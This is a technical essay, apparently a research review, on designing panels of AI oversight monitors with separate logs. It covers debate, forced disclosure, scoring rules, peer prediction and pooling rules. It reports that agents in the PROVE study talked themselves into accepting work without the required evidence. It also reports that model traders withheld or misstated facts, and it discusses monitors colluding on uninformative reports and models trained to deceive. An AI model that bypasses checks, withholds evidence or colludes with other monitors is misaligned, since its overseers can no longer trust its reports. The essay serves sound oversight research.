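The best-known successes of debate between language models come from a different arrangement, in which both debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debate helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

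Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer from this line of work that some of the earlier gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking.

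In the hidden-text experiments, both debaters could see the whole text but the judge could not, so each debater could quote any passage that helped its side. When monitors with separate logs debate, the debaters also have different information from each other. The success of debate in the hidden-text experiments is not evidence that debate can make up for that difference.

### A critic who chooses a side

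In three experiments from 2026, the judge saw the same problem as the advisers, whose main advantage was that they were more capable. Elasky and colleagues had one model, the proposer, solve a problem and defend its solution. In the debates, but not in the consultancies, a critic also read the solution and chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check.

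The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
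| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depends partly on how the judge is prompted, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings with clear gains, debate mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The critic in these pairings was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Because a better critic and a judge that checks the criticism were either both present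 or both absent, these five pairings cannot show which matters more, or whether both reflect general ability.

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the gain. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not produce as large a gain, so extra computation alone does not explain the critic's benefit.

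A monitor with its own log would easily meet the first condition, because it has evidence that the judge lacks. The second is harder to meet, because a judge that cannot open the log cannot check what the monitor reports. It may end up just summarising testimony, as the weaker judges did.

### People benefited, but most model judges did not

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects judges who start with a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and balanced those whose general belief about the topic was right against those whose belief was wrong. They also had language models with no planted beliefs judge the debates.

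| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. It significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, whereas the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's model would not lose accuracy by listening to an interested adviser.

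The human result is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, and the debate judges happened to start ten points lower. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Most of the larger models already knew the relevant facts. If this explanation is right, monitors with separate logs are better suited to debate than these results imply, as long as the debaters disclose what is in the logs.

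Discussion among several judges had mixed results. When people deliberated together after hearing a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy for panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges with conflicting assigned beliefs fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, also with conflicting beliefs, discussion without a forced consensus raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain. A designer whose judges are copies of one model should collect their verdicts separately. For a mixed panel, discussion is worth testing against a plain vote, a comparison Carro and colleagues did not make for such panels.

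### Letting the advisers change their minds

Debaters with assigned sides cannot concede, even when they discover that they are wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two debaters concede. In each turn, the debaters identify the premise or step that divides them, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

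The study compared this method with debate on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers initially disagreed and exactly one was right. It also tested double consultancy, in which the judge sees independent arguments from both advisers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger adviser alone |
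|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Debate gave these judges no useful help in choosing between the advisers' answers, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Disagreement resolution did better on average, but not better than always following the stronger adviser. For the first pair of advisers, it also did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution when the judge was more capable.

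The judge did little to resolve disagreements. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always adopted their answer, even when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and competent, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both advisers settle on a wrong answer.

The three monitors could fall into such a trap at once. They all favour letting the job through, so they have no crux to look for unless they exchange facts first.

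### No test with debaters who hold different evidence

None of these experiments gave debaters different private evidence, and one search of papers since 2025 found no experiment that did. *The Deliberative Illusion* comes close, because the group members in it had opposing views and held different facts from a news story. But its retention figures measure which facts remained in the members' messages, not whether a judge would reach the right verdict.

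A developer could run the missing experiment with the test cases described earlier. One debater would hold the command log and the file comparison, and the other would hold the download record. The developer would run each case twice, swapping the debaters' sides the second time, and count how many clues reached the judge and how often the verdict was right. The most useful comparison is with a judge who only reads the monitors' lists of findings. If that judge does as well, the debate adds work without improving the result.

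### Choices that affect disclosure

Debaters should have to quote their evidence in a form that someone can verify. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) required debaters to mark passages of evidence and give the address of each source, and its judging criteria penalised misrepresented evidence. With logs, a program can check that a quoted line exists and show the judge the lines around it. This stops debaters from inventing quotes, but they can still omit evidence that hurts their case. The 2025 paper's instructions even told debaters to prioritise sources that supported their own side.

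Cross-questions can bring out what a debater omits, but their usefulness depends on how the debater has to answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* required debaters to answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported their argument. Under that rule, a debater could easily evade "Is there anything else we should know?", but a program can check the answer to "Did any test run end before it finished, and on which line?" In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, which they note is consistent with Khan and colleagues' work. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' tests could already see the whole problem, so there was less for them to uncover by asking questions than there would be with a private log.

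Zhang and colleagues show how questions can serve as evidence. In their example, an adviser claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and a reviewer checks its requirements at random. If one of J requirements fails, a random check finds it with probability 1/J. The same method could test a monitor's claim that its log is clean, but it would be slow when there is only one clue. If the clue is in one of 50 blocks, the judge has to read 45 different blocks to have a 90% chance of finding it. Specific questions are a better use of the judge's attention, with some random checks for problems nobody thought to ask about.

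A duty to disclose goes further. Before the debate, each monitor would have to submit everything in its record that departs from the task's instructions, including facts that hurt its side. The third monitor would then have to list the unrequested package even if its role was to defend the job. This comes close to Milgrom's first case only if someone can detect a breach. The designer can give a second model the same record and compare the two lists, or plant known clues and count how many the monitor reports. (Payments for accurate reports are a separate way to encourage disclosure.)

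The designer must also decide whether to assign sides. If advisers choose their own, as the critics did in Elasky and colleagues' work, none has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. But three monitors at 12.9% would all choose to let the job through, and none would have a reason to bring out the clues. Assigning sides guarantees an opponent and may draw out more evidence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models tended to cite more evidence and examples when they argued against their prior beliefs. A judge who compared the arguments also rated the ones against prior beliefs as clearer and more relevant. If the designer assigns sides to monitors with separate records, the roles should rotate, as in the advocacy experiment, so that every monitor argues for a stop at some point.

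Where the access rules allow it, the designer can avoid the problem by separating disclosure from argument. The three monitors first submit their full lists without taking sides. A new model then reads the combined list and argues for a verdict, and a critic that has read the same list responds once. Both advisers have all the disclosed evidence, as the debaters in the hidden-text experiments did, and the judge can check each quoted line against the list. In the coding job, either adviser can show the judge all three clues, whichever monitor found them.

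## Rewarding members for revealing what they know

A duty to disclose works only if someone can check that members comply, and a monitor's own log is hard for others to check. A designer can also reward members for what they reveal. In an *NYU Law Review* article on why deliberating groups fail, Sunstein called changing private incentives the place to start. But rewards can help only if members stay silent because they have too little to gain from speaking.

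### Whether silence is a matter of motive

Rivalry makes people handle evidence badly. Wittenbaum and colleagues argued in 2004 that most hidden-profile studies assume cooperative members and so underestimate the effects of competition. Toma and Butera found in 2009 that group members did more to confirm their first preferences when they competed with each other. *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making* (Toma, Gilles and Butera, 2013) cites both and adds an experiment on individuals. Eighty students named a suspect in a car accident on partial evidence, then read facts from two invented colleagues. Half believed that solving the case would earn all three a promotion, and the other half believed that only one of them would be promoted.

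Students who competed kept their first suspect more often than those who cooperated (52.5% vs 25%) and found the right one less often (32.5% vs 60%). Nearly all of the difference came from students who also knew that their colleagues favoured other suspects. In that group, 14 of 20 competitors kept their first choice, compared with 4 of 20 cooperators. The students never had the chance to share their private clues, so the experiment shows that rivals discount one another's facts but doesn't test whether they withhold their own.

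Giving everyone the same financial interest does not solve the problem either. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2009) repeated Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment with money at stake. Each good attribute of the chosen candidate earned every member a dollar, and each bad one cost 50 cents. Groups found the best candidate in 2 of 18 cases when they argued from memory and in 12 of 12 when they could bring their notes. The rounds with notes always came last, but the groups had shown no sign of improving before then.

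Members in the first experiment remembered only a third of what they had read. A second experiment cut each candidate's attributes from 16 to seven, and members then recalled 85% correctly. Groups that shared everything they remembered should have succeeded 78% of the time, but they did so only 35% of the time. False memories were the main cause of the shortfall. Groups corrected 88% of mistakes about shared facts, because other members had read the same facts, but nobody could correct a mistake about a private fact. Lightle and colleagues estimate that correcting those mistakes at the same rate would have raised the success rate to 66.8%, eliminating nearly half of the failures.

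The perfect score with notes is surprising, because most people in Faulmüller and colleagues' study kept a wrong first choice even after seeing every fact. Members in Lightle and colleagues' study had also named a preference first, but each attribute had a fixed price, which left little room to play down an unwelcome one.

A monitor with its log in context can consult it, so it should make fewer of these mistakes, but it can still misquote or misread a line. A program can catch misquotations if every fact comes with its log line, and a second monitor reading the same log can catch misreadings.

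### What takes the place of motive in a trained model

A language model has no promotion to win, so its behaviour depends on what its training rewarded and, during a long job, on the feedback it receives. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how accurate feedback can teach models to stop asking for evidence. In each of ten episodes, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B completed a task and checked each other's work. The rule was to accept work only after receiving its complete log. In the main condition the logs were too long to send, so the rule required each copy to reject the other's work.

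The feedback, however, graded each verdict by whether the work was actually correct, which it was 87% of the time. An agent that obeyed the rule therefore learned in most episodes that its verdict had been wrong. In notes they kept between episodes, the agents convinced themselves to read the rule more loosely. Over the ten episodes, both agents accepted without evidence 65.0% of the time, although nobody had asked them to work together against the check.

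Giving each monitor a point for a right verdict would be an equally poor incentive for the three monitors to share clues. A monitor that finds a clue puts the chance of a fault at 12.9%, so its best verdict is still to let the job through. It expects to be right 87.1% of the time whether or not it mentions the clue. Rewarding the panel's joint verdict would only partly fix this. That verdict changes only when the third clue is reported, so a monitor that expects the others to withhold their clues gains nothing by reporting its own. A better reward would change with each clue reported.

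### Paying for the change in probability

A scoring rule pays forecasters according to the probability they stated and what then happened. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives the standard definition of a proper rule: forecasters maximise their expected score by stating what they believe. Some natural rules fail this test. If the developer paid monitors the probability they had given to the true outcome, a monitor that believed 12.9% would do best to report zero. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of that probability instead. A monitor that believes 12.9% and reports q then expects

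0.129 ln(q) + 0.871 ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.129.

The market scoring rule, which Hanson developed in the 2000s, applies this to a sequence of reports. The members take turns changing one public probability. Once the outcome is known, each member earns log(new/old), where "old" and "new" are the probabilities of that outcome before and after the member's change. In the coding job, the public probability of a fault starts at 3.6%, and each monitor in turn updates it using its own clue.

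| Report | Change in the probability of a fault | Payment if the fault is real | Payment if the job is sound | Payment the reporter expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6% to 12.9% | 1.28 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Second | 12.9% to 37.2% | 1.06 | −0.33 | 0.19 |
| Third | 37.2% to 70.3% | 0.64 | −0.75 | 0.23 |
| Total | 3.6% to 70.3% | 2.98 | −1.18 | |

A monitor that repeats the clean summary leaves the probability unchanged and scores ln(1), or zero. The rule therefore rewards only new information, which groups in hidden-profile tasks tend to leave out. An honest monitor still loses points when it reports a clue in a job that turns out to be sound, so the developer should judge a monitor by its average score over many jobs.

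The developer also has to learn the outcome. If people inspect only the jobs that the panel stops, the monitors' reports influence which jobs count toward their rewards, and this can distort the incentive. Inspecting a random sample of all jobs avoids the problem, as does planting faults in copies of old jobs.

### When members speak early and when they wait

A monitor with a clue can do better by reporting it at once than by waiting, because the other monitors may not have clues. This holds even though the last column of the table shows that the third reporter's expected reward is almost three times the first's. Suppose that each clue appears after 80% of faulty jobs and 20% of sound ones, which gives the factor of 4. A monitor that reports its clue first has an expected reward of 0.077. If it lets one colleague go first, there is a 28% chance that the colleague also has a clue, and its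 own report is then worth 0.19. Otherwise its report is worth only 0.02. Waiting is therefore worth 0.068 on average, less than the 0.077 for reporting first.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) proves that this holds in general. When the members' clues are substitutes in a strict sense, members reveal what they know as early as possible in every equilibrium. When the clues are complements in the same strict sense, members wait as long as they can. The theorems assume that different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so members can infer one another's evidence from their reports.

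In a simple case with two members, Alice has the first and third turns and Bob has the second. Bob has only one turn, so he reports honestly, and by the end the public probability reflects everything both know. The total they expect to earn is therefore fixed, and Alice earns the most when Bob earns the least. She should reveal her clue on her first turn if that makes Bob's clue add less, and wait until after he has reported if it would make his clue add more.

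The connector example shows how strong the second incentive can be. When 51% of orders and deliveries are type A, whoever reports first moves the probability of a match by about one percentage point and expects to earn 0.0002. The other member can then answer with certainty and expects to earn 0.69, so each member wants the other to go first.

Changing the scoring rule will not usually remove this incentive, because Chen and Waggoner find that designers cannot always choose a rule that turns given evidence into substitutes. A simpler remedy is to give each member only one turn, because members report honestly on their last turn, when they have nothing left to wait for. But if orders and deliveries are split exactly 50 to 50, honest probabilities stay at 50%, both members earn nothing, and the group learns nothing.

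### Markets with people and with language models

Markets have pooled separate evidence well in some experiments on people. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave participants different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's value. Prices from continuous trading came closer to the true value than the mean or median of individual estimates, or prices from a market with sealed bids. Only the best-informed participants benefited from their information, which could discourage others from gathering any.

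Maciejovsky and Budescu compared markets with discussion in *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* (2020). In a hidden-profile task, college students chose a candidate for a managerial job, either in face-to-face groups or through an online market. Groups did better when the participants' interests aligned, and markets did better when interests conflicted. Only the second result supports the claim in *Trust the Power of Markets*, Ober's account for the first author's university, that markets are more accurate. Participants trusted groups more in both cases and tended to overlook the harm that conflicts of interest did.

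The developer of AI monitors chooses what to reward them for, whereas people in a meeting already have their own interests. If the developer gives all the monitors the same goal, this result is a reason to use discussion rather than a market.

Language models have had mixed success as traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) ran 1,772 markets under the logarithmic market scoring rule. In each market, three models traded in a fixed order, and three yes-or-no facts determined the answer to the market's question. The study used eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

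| Level | Facts each trader knew | The answer is yes if | Actual facts | Median final probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two facts are yes | All yes | Almost 100% |
| Medium | One | All three are yes | Two yes, one no | Almost 100% |
| Hard | One | All three are yes | All yes | 73% |
| Very hard | Two | Exactly two are yes | All yes | 50% |

At the hard level, ideal traders would move the price to 25%, then 50%, then 100%, each inferring the earlier facts from the price. At the very hard level, the second trader should leave the price at 50%, and the third has to work out why it did not move. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier teams at the first three levels, but at the hardest level only 16.7% of their markets ended within ten points of the truth,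 compared with 18.7% for the earlier teams. The newer models' failures were safer, though, because more of them ended near 50% and fewer were confidently wrong.

In half of the markets, the traders could also post public comments. Stating their facts outright would have settled the answer, but allowing comments did not significantly improve accuracy. The comments averaged 40 words, while the traders' private notes averaged 83.5. Some of that gap may exist only because comments are naturally shorter than working notes. But Galanis also had another model classify the comments, and by its classifications traders withheld or misstated their facts more often at the harder levels, where others most needed them.

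Competition for profit probably contributed to this, although there were no markets with a shared goal to compare against. The third trader made about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second £100. Telling traders to maximise their profit over all rounds, instead of the current one, barely changed what they disclosed. A reward that appears only in the prompt may therefore have little effect on what members reveal.

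A market also does not help members who share blind spots. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on one model tended to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones.

### Paying for facts instead of numbers

A market pools beliefs but can leave out the evidence behind them. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) makes this objection and proposes a modified market in which experts publish their private information directly, so that the market has only public information to process. For the three monitors, the developer could have a separate model, called the reader, maintain the public probability. Each monitor submits facts with log lines, the reader updates its estimate, and the monitor earns the logarithm of the change.

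This works only if the reader weighs facts sensibly. Suppose it overreacts to the first clue and multiplies the odds by 40 instead of 4. Its estimated probability of a fault then rises to 59.7%, and a monitor that knows the true figure is 12.9% expects to lose 0.40 by disclosing. A reader that raises false alarms would therefore train the monitors to withhold what they know. The developer should calibrate the reader before using its estimates as rewards.

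Paying for facts in order still gives too little to whoever speaks first when the facts are complements. The developer can avoid this by having all the monitors submit their lists at once and paying each one for the difference its own list makes:

payment = ln P(outcome | all lists) − ln P(outcome | all lists except this member's).

Here P is the reader's probability for what turned out to be true. In the connector example, removing either fact takes the reader from certainty to about 50%, so each member earns about 0.69, even if the types are split exactly 50 to 50. In the coding job, removing any one clue lowers the reader's probability of a fault from 70.3% to 37.2%, so each monitor earns 0.64 if the fault is real and loses 0.75 if the job is sound.

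A member cannot affect the amount that the formula subtracts, so it can raise its reward only by improving the group's final estimate. This gives the members a common interest without rewarding a silent monitor for the others' work. The rewards may add up to more or less than the group's total gain, but this does not matter when they are used for training and are not money. However, if two monitors report the same fact, neither adds anything to the other's list, so neither is rewarded for it. If the developer has deliberately put two monitors on one log, the formula should remove both lists together and give both monitors the resulting reward.

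### When nobody learns the truth

For many jobs, the developer will never find out whether there was a fault. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a method for such cases in 2005, which they called peer prediction. It scores a report by how well it predicts what another member reports:

score = ln P(peer's report | this report) − ln P(peer's report).

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that this works only when a member's evidence is related to its peer's. Monitors with separate logs barely meet that condition. With the clue rates used above, finding a clue raises a monitor's estimate of the chance that a given colleague has one from 22.1% to 27.7%. Its expected score is 0.009 if it reports the clue and −0.006 if it hides it, and random variation could easily exceed that difference. In the connector example, the order gives no information about the delivery, so every report scores zero.

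The incentive is far stronger when two monitors read the same log. Suppose that each notices a clue 90% of the time when the log contains one, and never sees a clue that isn't there. A monitor that has found a clue then has an expected reward of 1.15 for reporting it and −1.85 for hiding it. Peer prediction is therefore better at checking evidence that two members share than at bringing out evidence that only one has. A developer using it should assign at least two monitors to each log.

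Even then, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that members can also settle on uninformative reports that score at least as well. If the scoring probabilities stay fixed, two monitors that always report a clue score 1.51 every time, compared with an average of 0.34 for honest ones. If the scorer learns that both always give the same report, the score falls to zero because the report no longer helps predict anything.

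*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that is zero for a member that always gives the same verdict. The score is based on a table of how often two members give each combination of verdicts over a batch of tasks. Suppose that they agree on "fault" four times, agree on "sound" four times, and disagree once in each direction. The determinant of this two-by-two table is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one member always says "sound", one row of the table is empty and the determinant is zero. The score is the product of the determinants from two separate batches.

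Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and with at least four tasks, honest reports maximise a member's expected reward whatever the others do. But a member that reverses all its verdicts would get the same reward, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. Including a few cases with known answers would reveal the reversal.

In experiments, several models judged whether another model's answer was correct and adjusted their judgements to earn a higher score. The method improved accuracy on standard question sets by more than 10% over existing methods. But all the judges saw the same answer, so the gain came from better judgement of shared evidence.

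Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction as a training signal in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from a model with only 135 million parameters, yet they worked better than direct judgments from a 7-billion-parameter model. The developer may therefore not need a scorer as capable as the monitors.

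The method was less dependable in other tests. When one copy of a model answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Across groups of questions, average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive members outscored honest ones once they made up half of a group of four. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, honest members mostly still scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four members were deceptive.

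Oversight logs don't resemble any of these question sets, so a developer would have to plant faults in the logs and check whether the high-scoring reports are accurate. Copies of one model may also share a blind spot, and peer prediction would then reward them for agreeing on the error.

### Training models to ask for evidence and send it

Luo and colleagues' remedy for unsupported approval was to change what training rewards. One option was to keep rewarding right verdicts and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. They show that if other right and wrong verdicts earn 1 and −1, the extra penalty has to exceed

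(4p − 2) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of work that is correct. At 87% this is about 11, and at 95% it is 36. The better the agents become at their tasks, the larger the penalty must be to keep the checks honest.

They therefore based the reward on evidence:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | 1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

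An agent without the log now does better to reject the work, however often the work is correct, and it may earn a higher reward if it obtains the log. A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the text, so the reward does not depend on another model's opinion. Each message earns the average reward of both verdicts, because it affects what both the sender and the recipient can check. This gives an agent a direct reason to send its own evidence.

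After fewer than 200 training interactions, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable loss of accuracy on their own tasks. The trained model still followed the rule when paired with an untrained copy, but the copy kept accepting without evidence, so every member of a panel needs the training.

The effect on disclosure was smaller. When messages were long enough to carry the log, the share of verdicts that accepted work with the log in hand rose from 40.5% to 50.5%. Agents were also asked to send one complete log, which they could do without judging what mattered. A monitor with 50,000 lines has to pick out the one that shows a test run ending early, a skill that training to forward a whole log does not teach.

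A developer could train that skill on copies of old jobs with planted faults, where the outcome is known, using the difference payment as the reward. The training set should include many sound jobs with stray clues, so that monitors do not learn to exaggerate the importance of harmless oddities.

Developers who cannot train their models can bring out private facts in other ways, such as forced disclosure or a controller like the one in *Consilience*, which requests evidence without rewarding anyone. They can still calculate the rewards for past jobs to measure how much each monitor's lists helped the reader. If a monitor's lists never improve the reader's estimate, either its stream contains no useful evidence or the monitor is failing to report it. Developers can find out which by planting a few clues in the stream and checking whether the monitor reports them.

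## Combining the disclosed evidence into one verdict

A formula or a judge has to combine the monitors' reports into one verdict. A formula is enough if the monitors sent probabilities, but if they sent facts, a judge has to weigh them. Either method can count the same evidence more than once. In the coding job, for example, all three monitors read the agent's clean summary before they opened their own records, so the summary influenced every report.

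### Four rules for three reports of 12.9%

The table shows four rules applied to the monitors' reports. The public odds are the odds based on the shared evidence alone, here 1 to 27, a probability of 3.6%.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of a fault | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No monitor is above 50% | None given | Let through |
| Average | (12.9% + 12.9% + 12.9%) / 3 | 12.9% | Let through |
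| Multiply the reported odds | (4/27)³ = 64/19,683 | 0.3% | Let through |
| Multiply, then divide by the square of the public odds | (64/19,683) × 27² = 64/27 | 70.3% | Stop |

Voting discards the most information. A monitor with one clue votes the same way as a monitor with none, because both monitors' estimates are below 50%. The designer could lower each monitor's threshold to 10%, so that one clue is enough for a vote to stop the job, and require all three votes. This gives the right verdict here, but only because the three clues are equally strong.

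An average cannot exceed the highest report, however many clues support it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases and only one case applies. For example, a developer might have one estimate for each of two versions of a program and not know which version the agent ran. The three clues are all true of the same job, so they are not alternatives. Some forecasting studies improved their scores by pushing the average further from 50%, a step called extremizing. Here it would move the estimate in the wrong direction, because doubling the logarithm of the odds lowers 12.9% to 2.1%, when the clues should move the estimate up from 3.6%.

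Multiplying the reported odds is closer to the right method but gives the worst answer. Each report of 4 to 27 already includes the public odds of 1 to 27, so the product counts each clue once but counts the past record and the clean summary three times.

The first three rules all let the job through, so a developer who scores only verdicts would not notice that the average is 40 times the product. The difference would show in the verdicts if the developer lowered the threshold to 10% for a risky kind of job.

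### Dividing out what everyone knows

The fourth rule follows from Bayes' rule. Let o be the public odds and oᵢ the odds that monitor i reports. A monitor gets from o to oᵢ by multiplying by the factor for its own clue, so that factor must be oᵢ/o. If the clues are independent given the truth, their factors multiply:

pooled odds = o × (o₁/o) × (o₂/o) × … × (oₙ/o) = o₁o₂…oₙ / oⁿ⁻¹.

The original example used the same assumption, applied separately to faulty jobs and to sound jobs. Across all jobs, the clues still tend to occur together, because a fault makes each one more likely.

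*A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (Bordley, 1982) derived a multiplicative rule for combining experts' probabilities from a set of axioms. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) derived the version above and extended it to more than two hypotheses and to members who start from different probabilities. Chu and Shen call this version corrected Bayesian pooling, and it recovered the exact answer from their three sensor readings.

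Dietrich's example shows why the members' reports alone are not enough to settle the group's verdict. Suppose every member puts a hypothesis at 70%. For a group of three, the rule returns 93% if the shared evidence alone gives 50%, because each member must have found further evidence for the hypothesis. It returns 70% if the shared evidence gives 70%, because nobody has found anything new. It returns 14% if the shared evidence gives 90%, because every member has found evidence against the hypothesis.

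The developer therefore needs a good estimate of the public odds. Chu and Shen got one by asking for a forecast based only on the shared evidence, and a developer can do the same with a copy of the model that reads only the summary. Using the past record of faults instead, with its odds of 1 to 9 in the coding job, gives a pooled figure of 20.8%, because the clean summary still counts three times. Pooling also magnifies errors in the estimate, since with three monitors the rule divides by the square of the public odds. If the copy estimates 7% instead of 3.6%, the pooled figure drops to 36.5% and the job goes ahead.

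Facts known to several members but not to all cause a different error. Suppose the first monitor's clue is the command that installed the unrequested package, and the third monitor's clue is the download of the same package. All three monitors still report 12.9%, and the rule still returns 70.3%. But there are now only two separate clues, so the right answer is 37.2% and the job should go through. Dietrich proves that even when separate observations are independent given the truth, the members' evidence is independent only if every fact known to more than one member is known to all.

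One remedy is to tell everyone the partly shared facts before anyone reports. Alternatively, the first and third monitors can submit a joint probability based only on what both know, which is 12.9% here. Multiplying their separate odds and dividing by these joint odds gives odds of 4 to 27. Adding the second monitor's clue raises the odds to 16 to 27, a probability of 37.2%. With more members and more overlaps, this procedure requires a joint report from every subgroup that shares information.

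Multiplying has long been criticised for ignoring dependence. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* criticised a related rule because it gave a decision maker no way to express how far an expert's assessment depended on the same information as the decision maker's own. The correction also cannot recover the reporting loss, which is the information that accurate probabilities leave out when facts matter only in combination. If the developer can't say which clues overlap, it is better to collect the facts.

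### When any monitor can raise the alarm

A developer can avoid pooling by letting any one monitor stop a job on its own. This catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Suppose again that each clue appears after 80% of faulty jobs and 20% of sound ones. Among 2,800 jobs with clean summaries, 100 are faulty and 2,700 are sound.

| Stop the job if | Faults missed, of 100 | Sound jobs stopped, of 2,700 | Share of stopped jobs with a fault |
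|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor has a clue | 0.8 | 1,318 | 7% |
| At least two have clues | 10.4 | 281 | 24% |
| All three have clues | 48.8 | 22 | 70% |

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. If they are equally bad, requiring three clues is best, as a 50% threshold implies. If a missed fault is 20 times as bad, requiring two clues is best. Stopping on any clue is best only when a missed fault is more than 108 times as bad as a false alarm.

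These figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent given the truth. Without independence, as Tammet and colleagues explain for two events, the chance that at least one occurs can lie anywhere between the larger probability and the sum of the two, capped at 100%. The same limits extend to more events, so three monitors that each stop 20% of sound jobs will together stop between 20% and 60% of them, compared with 48.8% if they err independently. Monitors that tend to err on the same jobs raise fewer false alarms as a group than independent ones, but they also miss more faults.

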